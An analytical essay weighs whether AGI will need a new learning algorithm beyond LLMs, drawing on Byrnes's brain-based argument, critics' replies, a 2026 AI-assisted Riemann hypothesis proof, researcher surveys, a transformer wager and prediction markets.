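The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks nearly all of it runs the same learning algorithm from a random starting state, and that this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how it works. He argues that if any of them were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a simulation that sees, talks and does science. But the existing simulations are only toy models.

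He also makes an argument about the whole brain that doesn't depend on the cortex being so uniform. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the human line split from the chimpanzees'. Yet people with that one design invented farming, computers and rockets.

Byrnes's example of AGI is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and takes it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects that LLMs will never do this, whatever training or tools developers add, and that a brain-like algorithm will replace them and do it with very little computation.

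| Step | Does Byrnes argue for it? | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| A general learning algorithm exists that nobody has yet found | Yes | The cortex |
| It is fairly simple | Yes, briefly | The small genome and the short time since the split from chimpanzees |
| LLMs will never reach superintelligence | No, he says outright that he won't | His view of how LLMs learn, which he explains elsewhere |
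| Training a human-level system will take about one gaming graphics card | No, he refers to an earlier essay | His opinions about what the brain computes |
| Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years | Yes, as a guess with reasons | The simple core, and the lack of any obvious bottleneck |

The best-supported step in the argument is that the algorithm exists, because brains learn to do science and no published program reproduces how they do it. But this shows only that one undiscovered route to general intelligence exists. Other routes may also work, just as engineers achieved flight with propellers rather than flapping wings.

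The genome sets a looser limit than it seems to. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, which is 2 bits per letter:

3 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 750 million bytes

The genome's 750 million bytes would hold a program of nearly 20 million lines. Karpathy's nanochat, which trains a small LLM from start to finish, has about 8,000. Most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain's learning algorithm, so the true limit is much lower, but it still allows for an algorithm far more complicated than an LLM's training code. The genome is too small to hold most of what an adult knows, so most of that knowledge must come from learning. The same is true of an LLM, which starts as a short program with random weights.

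Byrnes's figure for computation is a thousandth of what developers used to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so he has about 2 × 10^22 in mind. Ten H100s, a common type of AI chip, perform about 10^16 operations a second between them at full speed and would finish in

2 × 10^22 ÷ 10^16 = 2 million seconds, or 23 days

This roughly matches Byrnes's guess that training will take a couple of weeks. But in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match the brain. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's first thirty years would take about 10^24 operations, 50 times Byrnes's figure. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by several powers of ten, so Byrnes's figure is possible, but only if a low estimate is right and the algorithm is about as efficient as the brain's.

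### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers the research needed to get from the new kind of AI's first impressive results, such as useful research that LLMs can't do, to superintelligence. He thinks most of the difficulty comes before those first results. He says the *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions of person-years of research for the same stretch. He expects this stretch to take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run reaches superintelligence.

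He sees nothing that would slow progress between the first impressive results and superintelligence. In his view, LLMs became useful early because they imitate human text, but a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Once it could reach human understanding, a little more training would take it further. Developers could also make it larger, run it faster and copy it. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. His account doesn't depend on AI improving itself, which was central to Yudkowsky's older version of the scenario.

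A comment under the essay disputes nearly every part of this. The core of a modern LLM is also simple enough to explain in 30 pages, but developers still needed many years to get from the idea to today's models. According to the comment, early versions of a brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a human brain. They would first become useful on huge clusters, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine them with LLMs and let them imitate human text, which would make them useful sooner and the transition more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder such a system, since a person who doesn't understand a remark learns more by asking about it than by repeating it.

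The commenter also disputes the AlphaZero comparison. Chess and Go programs took years to pass through the human range. Even within AlphaZero's training, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one probably took 30 to 300 times more computation. The commenter measures that climb as 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, and expects AI that rivals top human experts to gain only about 1.2 for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the whole climb would take

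10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times more computation

Improvements to the algorithm could provide part of this, but they also take work. Byrnes is right that a gradual transition requires a bottleneck, and inefficient early versions are a plausible one. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is the weakest of the steps he argues for, because it assumes that the first version to attract attention is already close to the brain's efficiency.

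### Four objections and his replies

One objection is that companies spend billions of dollars looking for better algorithms, so somebody should have found a much more powerful one if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in the history of technology, but he lists valuable ideas that people overlooked for years, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, and Judea Pearl's simple framework for reasoning about cause and effect. In 2025 he also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that an idea can stay undiscovered, but none had attracted investment on the scale of AI. His better reply is that researchers have tried for decades to find out how the cortex works and still don't know.

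Another objection is that LLMs will reach superintelligence before any alternative is ready. Byrnes answers that they won't, "not soon, not ever", but gives no argument. He adds that he could be wrong and that people should plan for that possibility. This is a weak reply, and the rest of his forecast depends on it.

Some people accept that a new approach is coming but regard it as just another variety of machine learning. Byrnes replies that machine-learning algorithms can differ enormously, and his argument is stronger. LSTMs and transformers are both machine learning, for example, but they aren't equally good at using computation. Still, a new algorithm won't necessarily bring a jump, since the transformer was only about a year ahead of the trend when it appeared.

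Finally, LLM agents might discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects LLMs to remain research tools comparable to Google or a programming library. That estimate looks much too low given METR's finding that AI help probably explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Epoch AI's test, in which agents failed to match a recent training method developed by humans, fits his view better. He also says that he doesn't much care who makes the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. That is reasonable for someone studying the dangers, but it matters for forecasting, because if agents can search for new algorithms, the speed of progress in LLMs affects when a break in methods will come.

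### What he said about the agents of 2026

Coding agents improved a great deal in the months after Byrnes published his case. In an interview in early 2026, he said that he hadn't installed one but believed what users reported, and that he would probably have been surprised to hear earlier how capable LLMs would become. He withdrew his old prediction that they would "plateau", comparing them to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess. He now expected LLMs to keep improving but to remain permanently weaker than people in some respects.

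Byrnes sees the main weakness of LLMs as building new ideas on top of other new ideas. Humanity developed language, science and the modern economy without training data from outside. Byrnes doubts that millions of LLMs, sealed off for thousands of years with only a simulated world to explore, could do anything similar. An LLM can keep some new concepts in its context window (the text it can process at one time), but he thinks it can use a large body of connected concepts fluently only if training has built them into its weights.

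An obvious remedy is to train the model on what it has produced. Byrnes expects that it would also learn its own mistakes, build on them and eventually get worse. The mathematics gives him partial support. Suppose a model gives answer A 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent. If it trains on a fair sample of its answers, the proportions don't change on average. If it samples in a way that favours its likelier answers, for instance by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, A's share becomes

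0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69 per cent

and a second round brings it to 84 per cent, whether or not A is right. Something other than the model's own confidence has to pick out the correct answers. In mathematics and programming a computer can do this, so the difficulty is mainly in fields without a reliable check.

In mid-2026 he explained how he thinks LLMs get their abilities, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026). He accepts that reinforcement learning makes an enormous practical difference. But in his view it mostly improves a model's judgement about when to use reasoning strategies that it has already picked up from human text. He illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose a network with random weights solves a problem with probability 10^(−100), imitation raises this to 0.1 per cent, and reinforcement raises it to 90 per cent. In powers of two,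 the contributions are

imitation: log₂(10^(−3) ÷ 10^(−100)) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement: log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

By this measure, nearly all of the learning came from imitation, but the measure is a poor guide to what a model can achieve. If a problem takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, it will succeed on average once in 10^20 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it will succeed 36 per cent of the time. Byrnes says that such a change would not give the model a new way of solving the problem. He may be right, but the model would often solve a problem that it would previously never have solved in practice.

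He still held that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs never will, though he said he was stating this without defending it. He found it hard to say what this limitation would prevent LLMs from doing in the real world. He was confident that they could not invent technology centuries ahead of today's and colonize the galaxy, but they could achieve a great deal short of that without contradicting his view.

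### Yudkowsky and Christiano on overlooked insights

Byrnes traces the first of those objections to Paul Christiano, who debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021. Their exchange, *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, began with Yudkowsky's comments on an essay Christiano had written three years earlier. Christiano had predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, so AI would visibly transform the economy before growth became explosive.

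Christiano argued from how competitive industries behave that AGI should come from extending work investors can already see. Before anyone can build an AI worth trillions of dollars, somebody can build a worse one worth billions. Companies will compete to build the worse one, and by the time AGI is close they will already have made most of the large, easy improvements. He said GPT-3 didn't seem to him to lack a "core of generality", and he expected systems like it to improve smoothly up to human level and beyond.

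Yudkowsky expected that markets had missed an important insight, and he thought one group might find it while everyone else was scaling up something less effective. His main example was the short evolutionary step from apes to humans. He also distrusted smooth curves as evidence, because researchers could extrapolate a language model's prediction error but couldn't use the curve to predict when a model would be able to write programs. He doubted there would be much economic warning, since regulation could keep weaker AI out of industries such as housing and medicine until much stronger AI arrived.

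Christiano gave much the same answer on evolution as AI Impacts did, that AI companies are looking for useful abilities and so would develop weak versions of them early. He and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to test their views. Christiano wanted predictions about the next few years. Yudkowsky's position implied few that differed from Christiano's, because he thought the trends can look ordinary until shortly before the end.

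The disagreement is mainly about how large an improvement a well-funded field can overlook, and for how long. The Chinchilla correction gives each side some support, since leading laboratories missed the mistake for two years but found it once it became expensive. Since 2021, the best systems have come from a large industry, not from the kind of small group that Yudkowsky once expected to build superintelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* notes that this former expectation has been cited as a reason to doubt his judgement. Byrnes still holds it. Nothing that has happened so far can refute it, because he and Yudkowsky expect the overlooked approach to seem unimportant until late.

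### What other researchers say is missing

Most critics of current methods are less radical than Byrnes. Genewein and colleagues think the main things missing are continual learning, longer memory and agents that work reliably for long periods. They consider these evolutions of the current approach and think such additions may be enough.

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop an alternative to LLMs. He thinks AI needs a model of the physical world that it can use for planning, and that it can't get one from text alone. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, the child has received

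16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 10^14 bytes

which is about as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. (Children who are born blind also become intelligent, so this can't be the whole explanation.) His proposed design predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next in a video, not every pixel. In 2025 Meta published a version called V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video. After a further 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories it had not seen before.

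LeCun has also argued that LLMs can't be reliable over long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at one in a thousand and n at 10,000, this probability is about 1 in 22,000. The performance of reasoning models has largely refuted this argument. These models often reach the right answer after writing tens of thousands of tokens, because they can correct mistakes along the way.

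François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. In 2019 he published a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. GPT-4o got about 5 per cent of them right. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with far more computation. Chollet released a harder version in March 2025, when the best models scored only a few per cent. Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 85 per cent. A third version, which consists of small games without instructions, came out in March 2026. The best models scored under 1 per cent at release, but low scores on the earlier versions had not lasted long. Chollet's company, Ndea, is working on program synthesis, in which a neural network guides a search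 for a short program that fits the examples. Researchers have published work on both neural networks and program search for decades. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt combined the two by having GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle, and solved half of a public ARC-AGI-1 test set.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers LLMs a dead end because they learn what people would say rather than what results from their own actions. He wants agents that pursue goals and learn continually from their own experience. A paper he co-wrote, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024), shows why continual learning is difficult. The researchers trained ordinary networks on a long series of image-sorting tasks. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early in the series to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden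 layers achieves. Resetting a few little-used units at every step largely prevented the decline. Nobody has shown that this is enough for an agent that keeps learning over a long period of use.

Llion Jones, who co-wrote the transformer paper and co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, now argues that the field puts too much of its effort into transformers. In 2025 Sakana published the Continuous Thought Machine, a network in which each unit keeps a short history of its inputs and the timing between units carries information, as it may in the brain. So far Sakana has demonstrated it mainly on small tasks such as mazes. The company also develops evolutionary search. Its Darwin Gödel Machine, created with the University of British Columbia, is a coding agent that uses an ordinary LLM to rewrite its own program and keeps the versions that work. It raised its score on a software-engineering test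 from 20 to 50 per cent.

| Who | What is missing | Do published methods address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Continual learning, longer memory, reliable agents | Yes, though not yet fully |
| LeCun | A world model for planning | Yes, for short physical tasks |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | Yes, and scores on his first two tests rose quickly |
| Sutton | Goals and lifelong learning from experience | Partly |
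| Sakana AI | Timing between units, evolutionary search | Yes, mostly on a small scale |
| Byrnes | The learning algorithm of the cortex | No |

Only Byrnes clearly predicts a break in methods. If LeCun or Chollet is right, AGI will look very different from an LLM, but researchers have already published most of the general ideas behind it. Sutton falls in between, because he has described the agent he wants but says some of its parts don't yet work reliably.

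### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Mathematics provided an unusually clear test of these arguments in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies the best possible bound on how irregularly the primes are spaced. Byrnes used it to illustrate how a valuable idea could stay hidden for a long time. He suggested that even billions of dollars might not have been enough to find a proof, and that the proof might still be simple.

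On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude, the company's LLM. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the announcement came exactly six months after OpenAI reported that an LLM had solved a fairly well-known problem for the first time. In July, Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, carried a million-dollar prize, and in October it released 706 further results.

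These successes might have reflected a lucky choice of problems, since AI companies can try many and report the ones their systems solve. This explanation is much less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), observes that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

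Alpöge says he decided to combine two quite different ideas, one of them very recent, that had appeared together in a simplified setting, and that he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude far outpaced him. The proof builds on Stepanov's method, which establishes a version of the hypothesis for polynomials by constructing an expression that equals zero many times over at the same points. This repetition has no direct equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed that for a sum over the prime powers up to X, the chain should have √X links, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand links. Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days, from a related result by OpenAI on 6 October to 16 November.

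Much less is public about the model and its training. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Persiflage can't tell how much of the success came from Alpöge's skill at directing AI and how much from better models and more computation. An earlier result gives some idea of how Anthropic's systems work on such problems. In August the company asked an unreleased research version of Claude to settle the hypothesis. It failed, but produced a new theorem about the same function. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the work of one copy of Claude involved. A coordinating copy had told it to develop a particular idea. It worked for three and a half hours, made 53 calls to software tools, found that the idea didn't work, and then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested. This arrangement of LLM agents and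 tools would be familiar to developers, but Anthropic may have trained the model by methods it hasn't published, and may have changed the system before November.

The outcome gives mixed support to Byrnes's argument that valuable ideas can stay hidden. Mathematicians failed to find the proof for 167 years, but it came from a large company and a descendant of the most visible and best-funded approach to AI, which is where Christiano would have looked. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, has a rival proof that runs to 940 pages, but he says it is far from ready, so nobody can yet say whether people would soon have found a proof without AI.

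The proof also doesn't look simple so far. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that two independently written checkers accepted it. Alpöge also tried to write a version for human readers, but *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that he called it unreadable. He expects others to simplify the argument enormously, and a shorter Lean version appeared within five days. A simple core may therefore still emerge, but Claude and Alpöge completed the proof without finding it first.

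The proof is stronger evidence against the view that LLMs can only repeat what people already know. Williams recalls the mathematician Terence Tao saying in March that the problem probably required either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Claude helped to make such a connection. In Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, the Oxford number theorist James Maynard said that the problem behind the August theorem had needed a real new idea, which Claude's result seemed to provide. Anthropic described the same result more modestly, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Both descriptions can be true, since new mathematics usually builds on old.

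Byrnes had written in mid-2026 that specialists could quickly fit the recent AI results into concepts they already had, whereas a student needs years to master a new field. The Riemann proof is harder to absorb. Rubinstein wrote a guide to it with the help of three AI systems, and the second draft ran to 265 pages and still assumed thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove but that the Lean version covers. The difficulty may only reflect the proof's length and rough condition. The guide also lists the published results on which the Lean version relies, so much of the mathematics was already in print.

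The result is weaker evidence about the abilities that Byrnes considers most important. A human expert chose Claude's direction, and a program could reject every faulty step. Byrnes himself says that LLMs do best where they have plenty of human work to learn from and an automatic check, and mathematics has both. Williams raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Six weeks is also too short to test whether an AI can keep building on its own discoveries for years. Developers could test that directly by giving a group of agents a young field with no proof checker and no human guidance, and seeing after a year whether they had developed concepts that specialists found worth learning.

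## What surveys and wagers say

Few researchers go as far as Byrnes, but many doubt that current methods are enough for AGI. The most widely cited figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, which surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

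### Scaling up and using known methods

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites an AAAI survey in which 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The press took this as a judgment on the whole industry. Landymore's headline, which begins *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, calls the industry's spending a dead end.

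The question was much narrower than that. Someone could answer "very unlikely" because they expected AGI to need an undiscovered learning algorithm, a transformer with a better memory, or an LLM combined with older software for logic. Only the first would be a break in methods. Genewein and colleagues, who think AGI will need some evolutions of the current approach but perhaps nothing more, could also have answered "unlikely".

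Another part of the survey suggests that many respondents had old methods in mind. AAAI asked what minimum share of the techniques behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning programs that apply explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent said at least half. Researchers have worked on symbolic AI since the 1950s, so these respondents expected a large change from today's LLMs but not necessarily a new kind of component. Similarly, the report's chapter on robots and other AI with a physical body says researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for human-level performance.

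The 76 per cent may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on AI with a physical body. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* puts the share for public perceptions at 36 per cent. If the share for AGI was in the same range, the majority was between 110 and 200 people, who were probably more interested in AGI than their colleagues.

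They also answered before most of the progress that now seems relevant. AAAI published the results in March 2025, six months after the first reasoning models and before the agents and mathematical proofs of 2026. Events have supported the majority in one respect, since GPT-4.5 showed that pretraining ever larger models was not enough. But reinforcement learning, the method that helped, was already in the textbooks.

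Francesca Rossi, who led the report as AAAI's president, works at IBM, which sells small language models to businesses. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, she argues that AI still struggles with fundamental reasoning and must "truly understand, not just predict". IBM would benefit if model size mattered less, but that is no reason to think this interest influenced the respondents.

### Later surveys

A better survey would ask whether AGI will depend on a method that nobody has published yet. It would then ask respondents who said no whether the right combination of methods is also known. Later surveys have mostly asked about dates, risks or politics.

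O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in March 2026, but collected the answers in June and July 2024, before the first reasoning models. They wanted to know what researchers worry about. They also object to surveys that ask researchers for predictions, because they think a single forecast hides how uncertain and divided scientists normally are.

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer in April and May 2026, when it asked its panel of experts which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary of the main results, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), leaves those answers out and gives the dates. The institute's AGI has to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost at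 most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert put a quarter of the probability before 2039, which implies roughly

0.80 × 0.25 = 20 per cent

for AGI by then. Two experts could both give this figure for opposite reasons. One might think that engineers need another decade or more to make known methods reliable, and the other that a discovery is needed and has a small chance of coming each year.

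Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report a split that looks more like the dispute over methods. Of 350 foreign policy experts, 46 per cent expected that only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54 per cent expected that dozens of states and other actors would. Brandt and Segal suggest that the first group expects scaling to keep working and remain expensive, while the second expects breakthroughs that make AI cheaper. This is their interpretation, and an expert could also expect the ability to spread because existing methods leak or chips become cheaper.

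The most recent statement from a group of specialists came in November 2026 from AI100, a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that its 12-person panel concluded that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is running short of good new data and affordable computation. The panel also concluded that the next phase will depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. None of these requires a break in methods, and developers were already pursuing all three. The panel is not entirely independent of AAAI's, because its chair, Michael Wooldridge, sat on the AAAI panel and another member, Peter Norvig, contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI.

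### The Frankle–Rush wager

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the record in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027. The bet should be settled within weeks. *Is attention all you need?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, reproduces the terms.

Frankle bet on the transformer, and Rush bet against it. Frankle was then chief scientist of MosaicML, a company that helped customers train their own language models and whose business depended on demand for transformers. Rush, a Cornell professor who also worked at the AI company Hugging Face, has done research on state-space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer that includes Mamba.

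Frankle has since explained his reasoning in a podcast. According to TubeGraph, which publishes video summaries, he thinks science advances in big leaps followed by long periods of consolidation, so it is "ahistorical" to expect something to far outperform the transformer at any moment. He also says that researchers might have scaled up LSTMs instead, and that it is unclear whether transformers are fundamentally better or simply received most of the effort.

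As of early December 2026, Frankle is very likely to win. *Transformers or Not?* (2026), a June article in the newsletter TheSequence, calls the transformer "the reference architecture for serious AI" because it improves so smoothly with more data and computation. Google has described earlier Gemini models as transformers, and there is no public sign that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which make the strongest models, has abandoned the design. But all three companies keep the details of their models secret, so outsiders can't confirm who has won without trusting them.

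The harder problem is deciding what "Transformer-like" means. A Manifold user asked whether mixture-of-experts models count, and another reported Rush's answer that they do if the experts are transformers. That answer doesn't cover hybrids, which use attention in some layers and something else in the rest. One trader brought up Jamba, a 2024 model that combines attention with Mamba.

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a more precise rule. A model qualifies if attention layers do most of the work of passing information between different parts of the text. The rule counts linear attention, the kind without a softmax, as attention. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much depends on that clause. As first released, it used ordinary attention in 24 of its 93 text layers and Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, in the rest. Counting layers gives

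ordinary attention only: 24 ÷ 93 ≈ 26 per cent

linear attention included: 93 ÷ 93 = 100 per cent

So K3 is either entirely a transformer or mostly something else, depending on the definition. There is no natural mathematical boundary between the two. In 2024 Tri Dao and Albert Gu, who invented Mamba, showed that a large class of state-space models can be rewritten as a form of linear attention. If "Transformer-like" is read generously, even a pure Mamba model might qualify, and Rush could hardly have won the bet.

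### Two markets, two answers

Forecasters on two sites gave very different probabilities for nearly the same proposition. In May 2024 Metaculus, which combines probabilities submitted by its users, opened a question about the same date as the wager.

| Date | Site | Chance that transformers still lead |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | 90% |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% |
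| November 2025 | Metaculus | 98% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% |

The wording doesn't explain the gap. Metaculus asks about "transformer models", which sounds stricter than Manifold's "Transformer-like", so its forecasters should have given a lower chance. Manifold's traders may have worried more about how Frankle and Rush would rule on a hybrid, since the market simulates an actual bet between the two.

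Lack of interest is a better explanation. A trader who believed the Metaculus figure of 98 per cent could have bought shares on Manifold at 64 in April 2026 and expected to make

0.98 ÷ 0.64 − 1 ≈ 53 per cent

in under nine months. In a busy market with real money, people would have bought until the price rose. But the profit was in play money, and the number of traders had grown by only three since August, from 126 to 129. Metaculus had just 19 forecasters in November, though they could update their estimates without paying anything. Its figure now looks better, but neither site had enough active participants for its exact percentage to mean much.

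Manifold's other probabilities aren't very consistent with each other either. In *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, a market with ten traders, the chance that the leading model will still use a transformer-like design is 63 per cent. That is almost the same as for the wager, which ends a year earlier. The market on the first AGI stood at 51 per cent in February 2026. Since that market has no fixed date, a trader who expects AGI in 2045 could bet against transformers while expecting them to dominate for another ten years.

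Even a well-traded market on transformers would be weak evidence about whether AGI needs a break in methods. The transformer might lose its lead to a hybrid of attention and Mamba, which would only recombine published methods. And if a laboratory discovered a completely new way for transformers to learn from experience, traders who had bet on the transformer would win despite the break in methods.

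### The May 2026 debate on what comes next

In May 2026 four researchers, all with a commercial interest in the answer, publicly debated what should follow the transformer. Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote the transformer paper and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, whose products depend on large transformers. Llion Jones, another co-author, runs research at Sakana AI, which develops alternatives. Mathias Lechner co-founded Liquid AI, which sells small models that can run on phones and laptops. Adrian Kosowski is chief scientific officer of Pathway, which is developing a brain-inspired design called Dragon Hatchling.

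Small companies can't outspend OpenAI on computation, so they have a reason to stress architecture. OpenAI has the opposite incentive, because a design that made small models as good as large ones would reduce the value of its data centres. There are also serious technical arguments for change. One is the growing amount of computation that attention needs on long texts. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach regards this as a mathematical limit that better engineering won't remove.

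The proposed successors to the transformer have more in common with it than the debate suggests. Liquid AI's LFM2 models, from 2025, use short convolutions in ten of their sixteen blocks and ordinary attention in the other six. In Dragon Hatchling, simple units strengthen their connections as they process a text, as some neuroscientists think the brain does, but the mathematics is a form of linear attention. Pathway reported in 2025 that the design performed about as well as transformers like GPT-2 of the same size, up to a billion weights. Sakana's Continuous Thought Machine departs further from the transformer but still uses attention and is trained by gradient descent.

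If one of these designs replaced the transformer, Genewein and colleagues might well call it a paradigm shift, but an engineer who had kept up with the literature would still recognize most of the parts. The debate was therefore mainly about which published ideas to combine and scale up, and much less about whether researchers need a new idea.

### How many breakthroughs remain

The heads of AI companies often give a number of breakthroughs still needed for AGI, or say that no more are needed.

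| Speaker | Date | View | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | November 2023 | Another breakthrough is needed | Sells LLMs |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Sells LLMs and needs money for data centres |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | The age of scaling is over and research matters more again | Raised money for research, with no product |
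| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | One or two more breakthroughs may be needed | Sells LLMs, and has a large research staff |
| Yann LeCun, Advanced Machine Intelligence | January 2026 | A completely different approach is needed | Is developing one |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | Computation and data matter far more than clever new methods | Sells LLMs and needs money for data centres |

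AI company leaders' views mostly match their commercial interests. Fortune (2025) points out that optimistic predictions from Altman and Amodei help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and energy. Sutskever said he had ideas about why models generalize so much worse than people but couldn't discuss them freely, as one would expect from someone whose company depends on those ideas.

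Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. LeCun still worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on LLMs, when he told AFP in February 2025 that scaling them up would not lead to human-level AI. His opinion therefore can't have come from his later start-up. Hassabis has LLMs to sell, yet at Davos in January 2026 he called today's systems "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

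Hassabis and LeCun disagree much more than their shared pessimism suggests. Hassabis expects large models like today's to be a key component of AGI, and the missing pieces he names include continual learning and better memory. Genewein and colleagues, who work at his company, classify both as evolutions of the current approach, so the breakthroughs Hassabis has in mind may be extensions of published methods. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026), a digest of eight interviews from that month, lists continual learning, long-term planning, world models and robustness as the main gaps. All four have large research literatures.

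Altman's two statements show how easily such a count can change. In November 2023 he said that pushing LLMs further would not be enough for AGI. Fourteen months later he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build it. OpenAI had released o1 in between. If o1 was the breakthrough he had been waiting for, it was built from techniques published years before his 2023 statement.

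## Forecasting when the parts may be known but the combination is not

Forecasting AGI from a count of missing breakthroughs requires estimating how long they will take. People who think current methods are enough can extend existing trends, but those who expect a discovery have to estimate when it will come without knowing what it is.

### If current methods are enough

Scaling is the only route to more advanced AI for which forecasters can fit a model to past data, according to Genewein and colleagues. Effective computation is easier to predict than the capability it will produce, because computation has grown fairly steadily for a decade. Another three years at the same pace would multiply it by a thousand. With computation growing exponentially, capability would also grow exponentially if the two were proportional, but only linearly if each further step in capability took ten times as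 much computation as the last.

Many forecasters skip the conversion and extend a measure of capability directly. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, says that METR's time horizon doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months after that. The best models by then often completed software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. Suppose that AGI needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 16 hours, that requires

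log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7 doublings

At four months each, the seventh doubling comes in late 2028. At seven months each, it comes in the summer of 2030.

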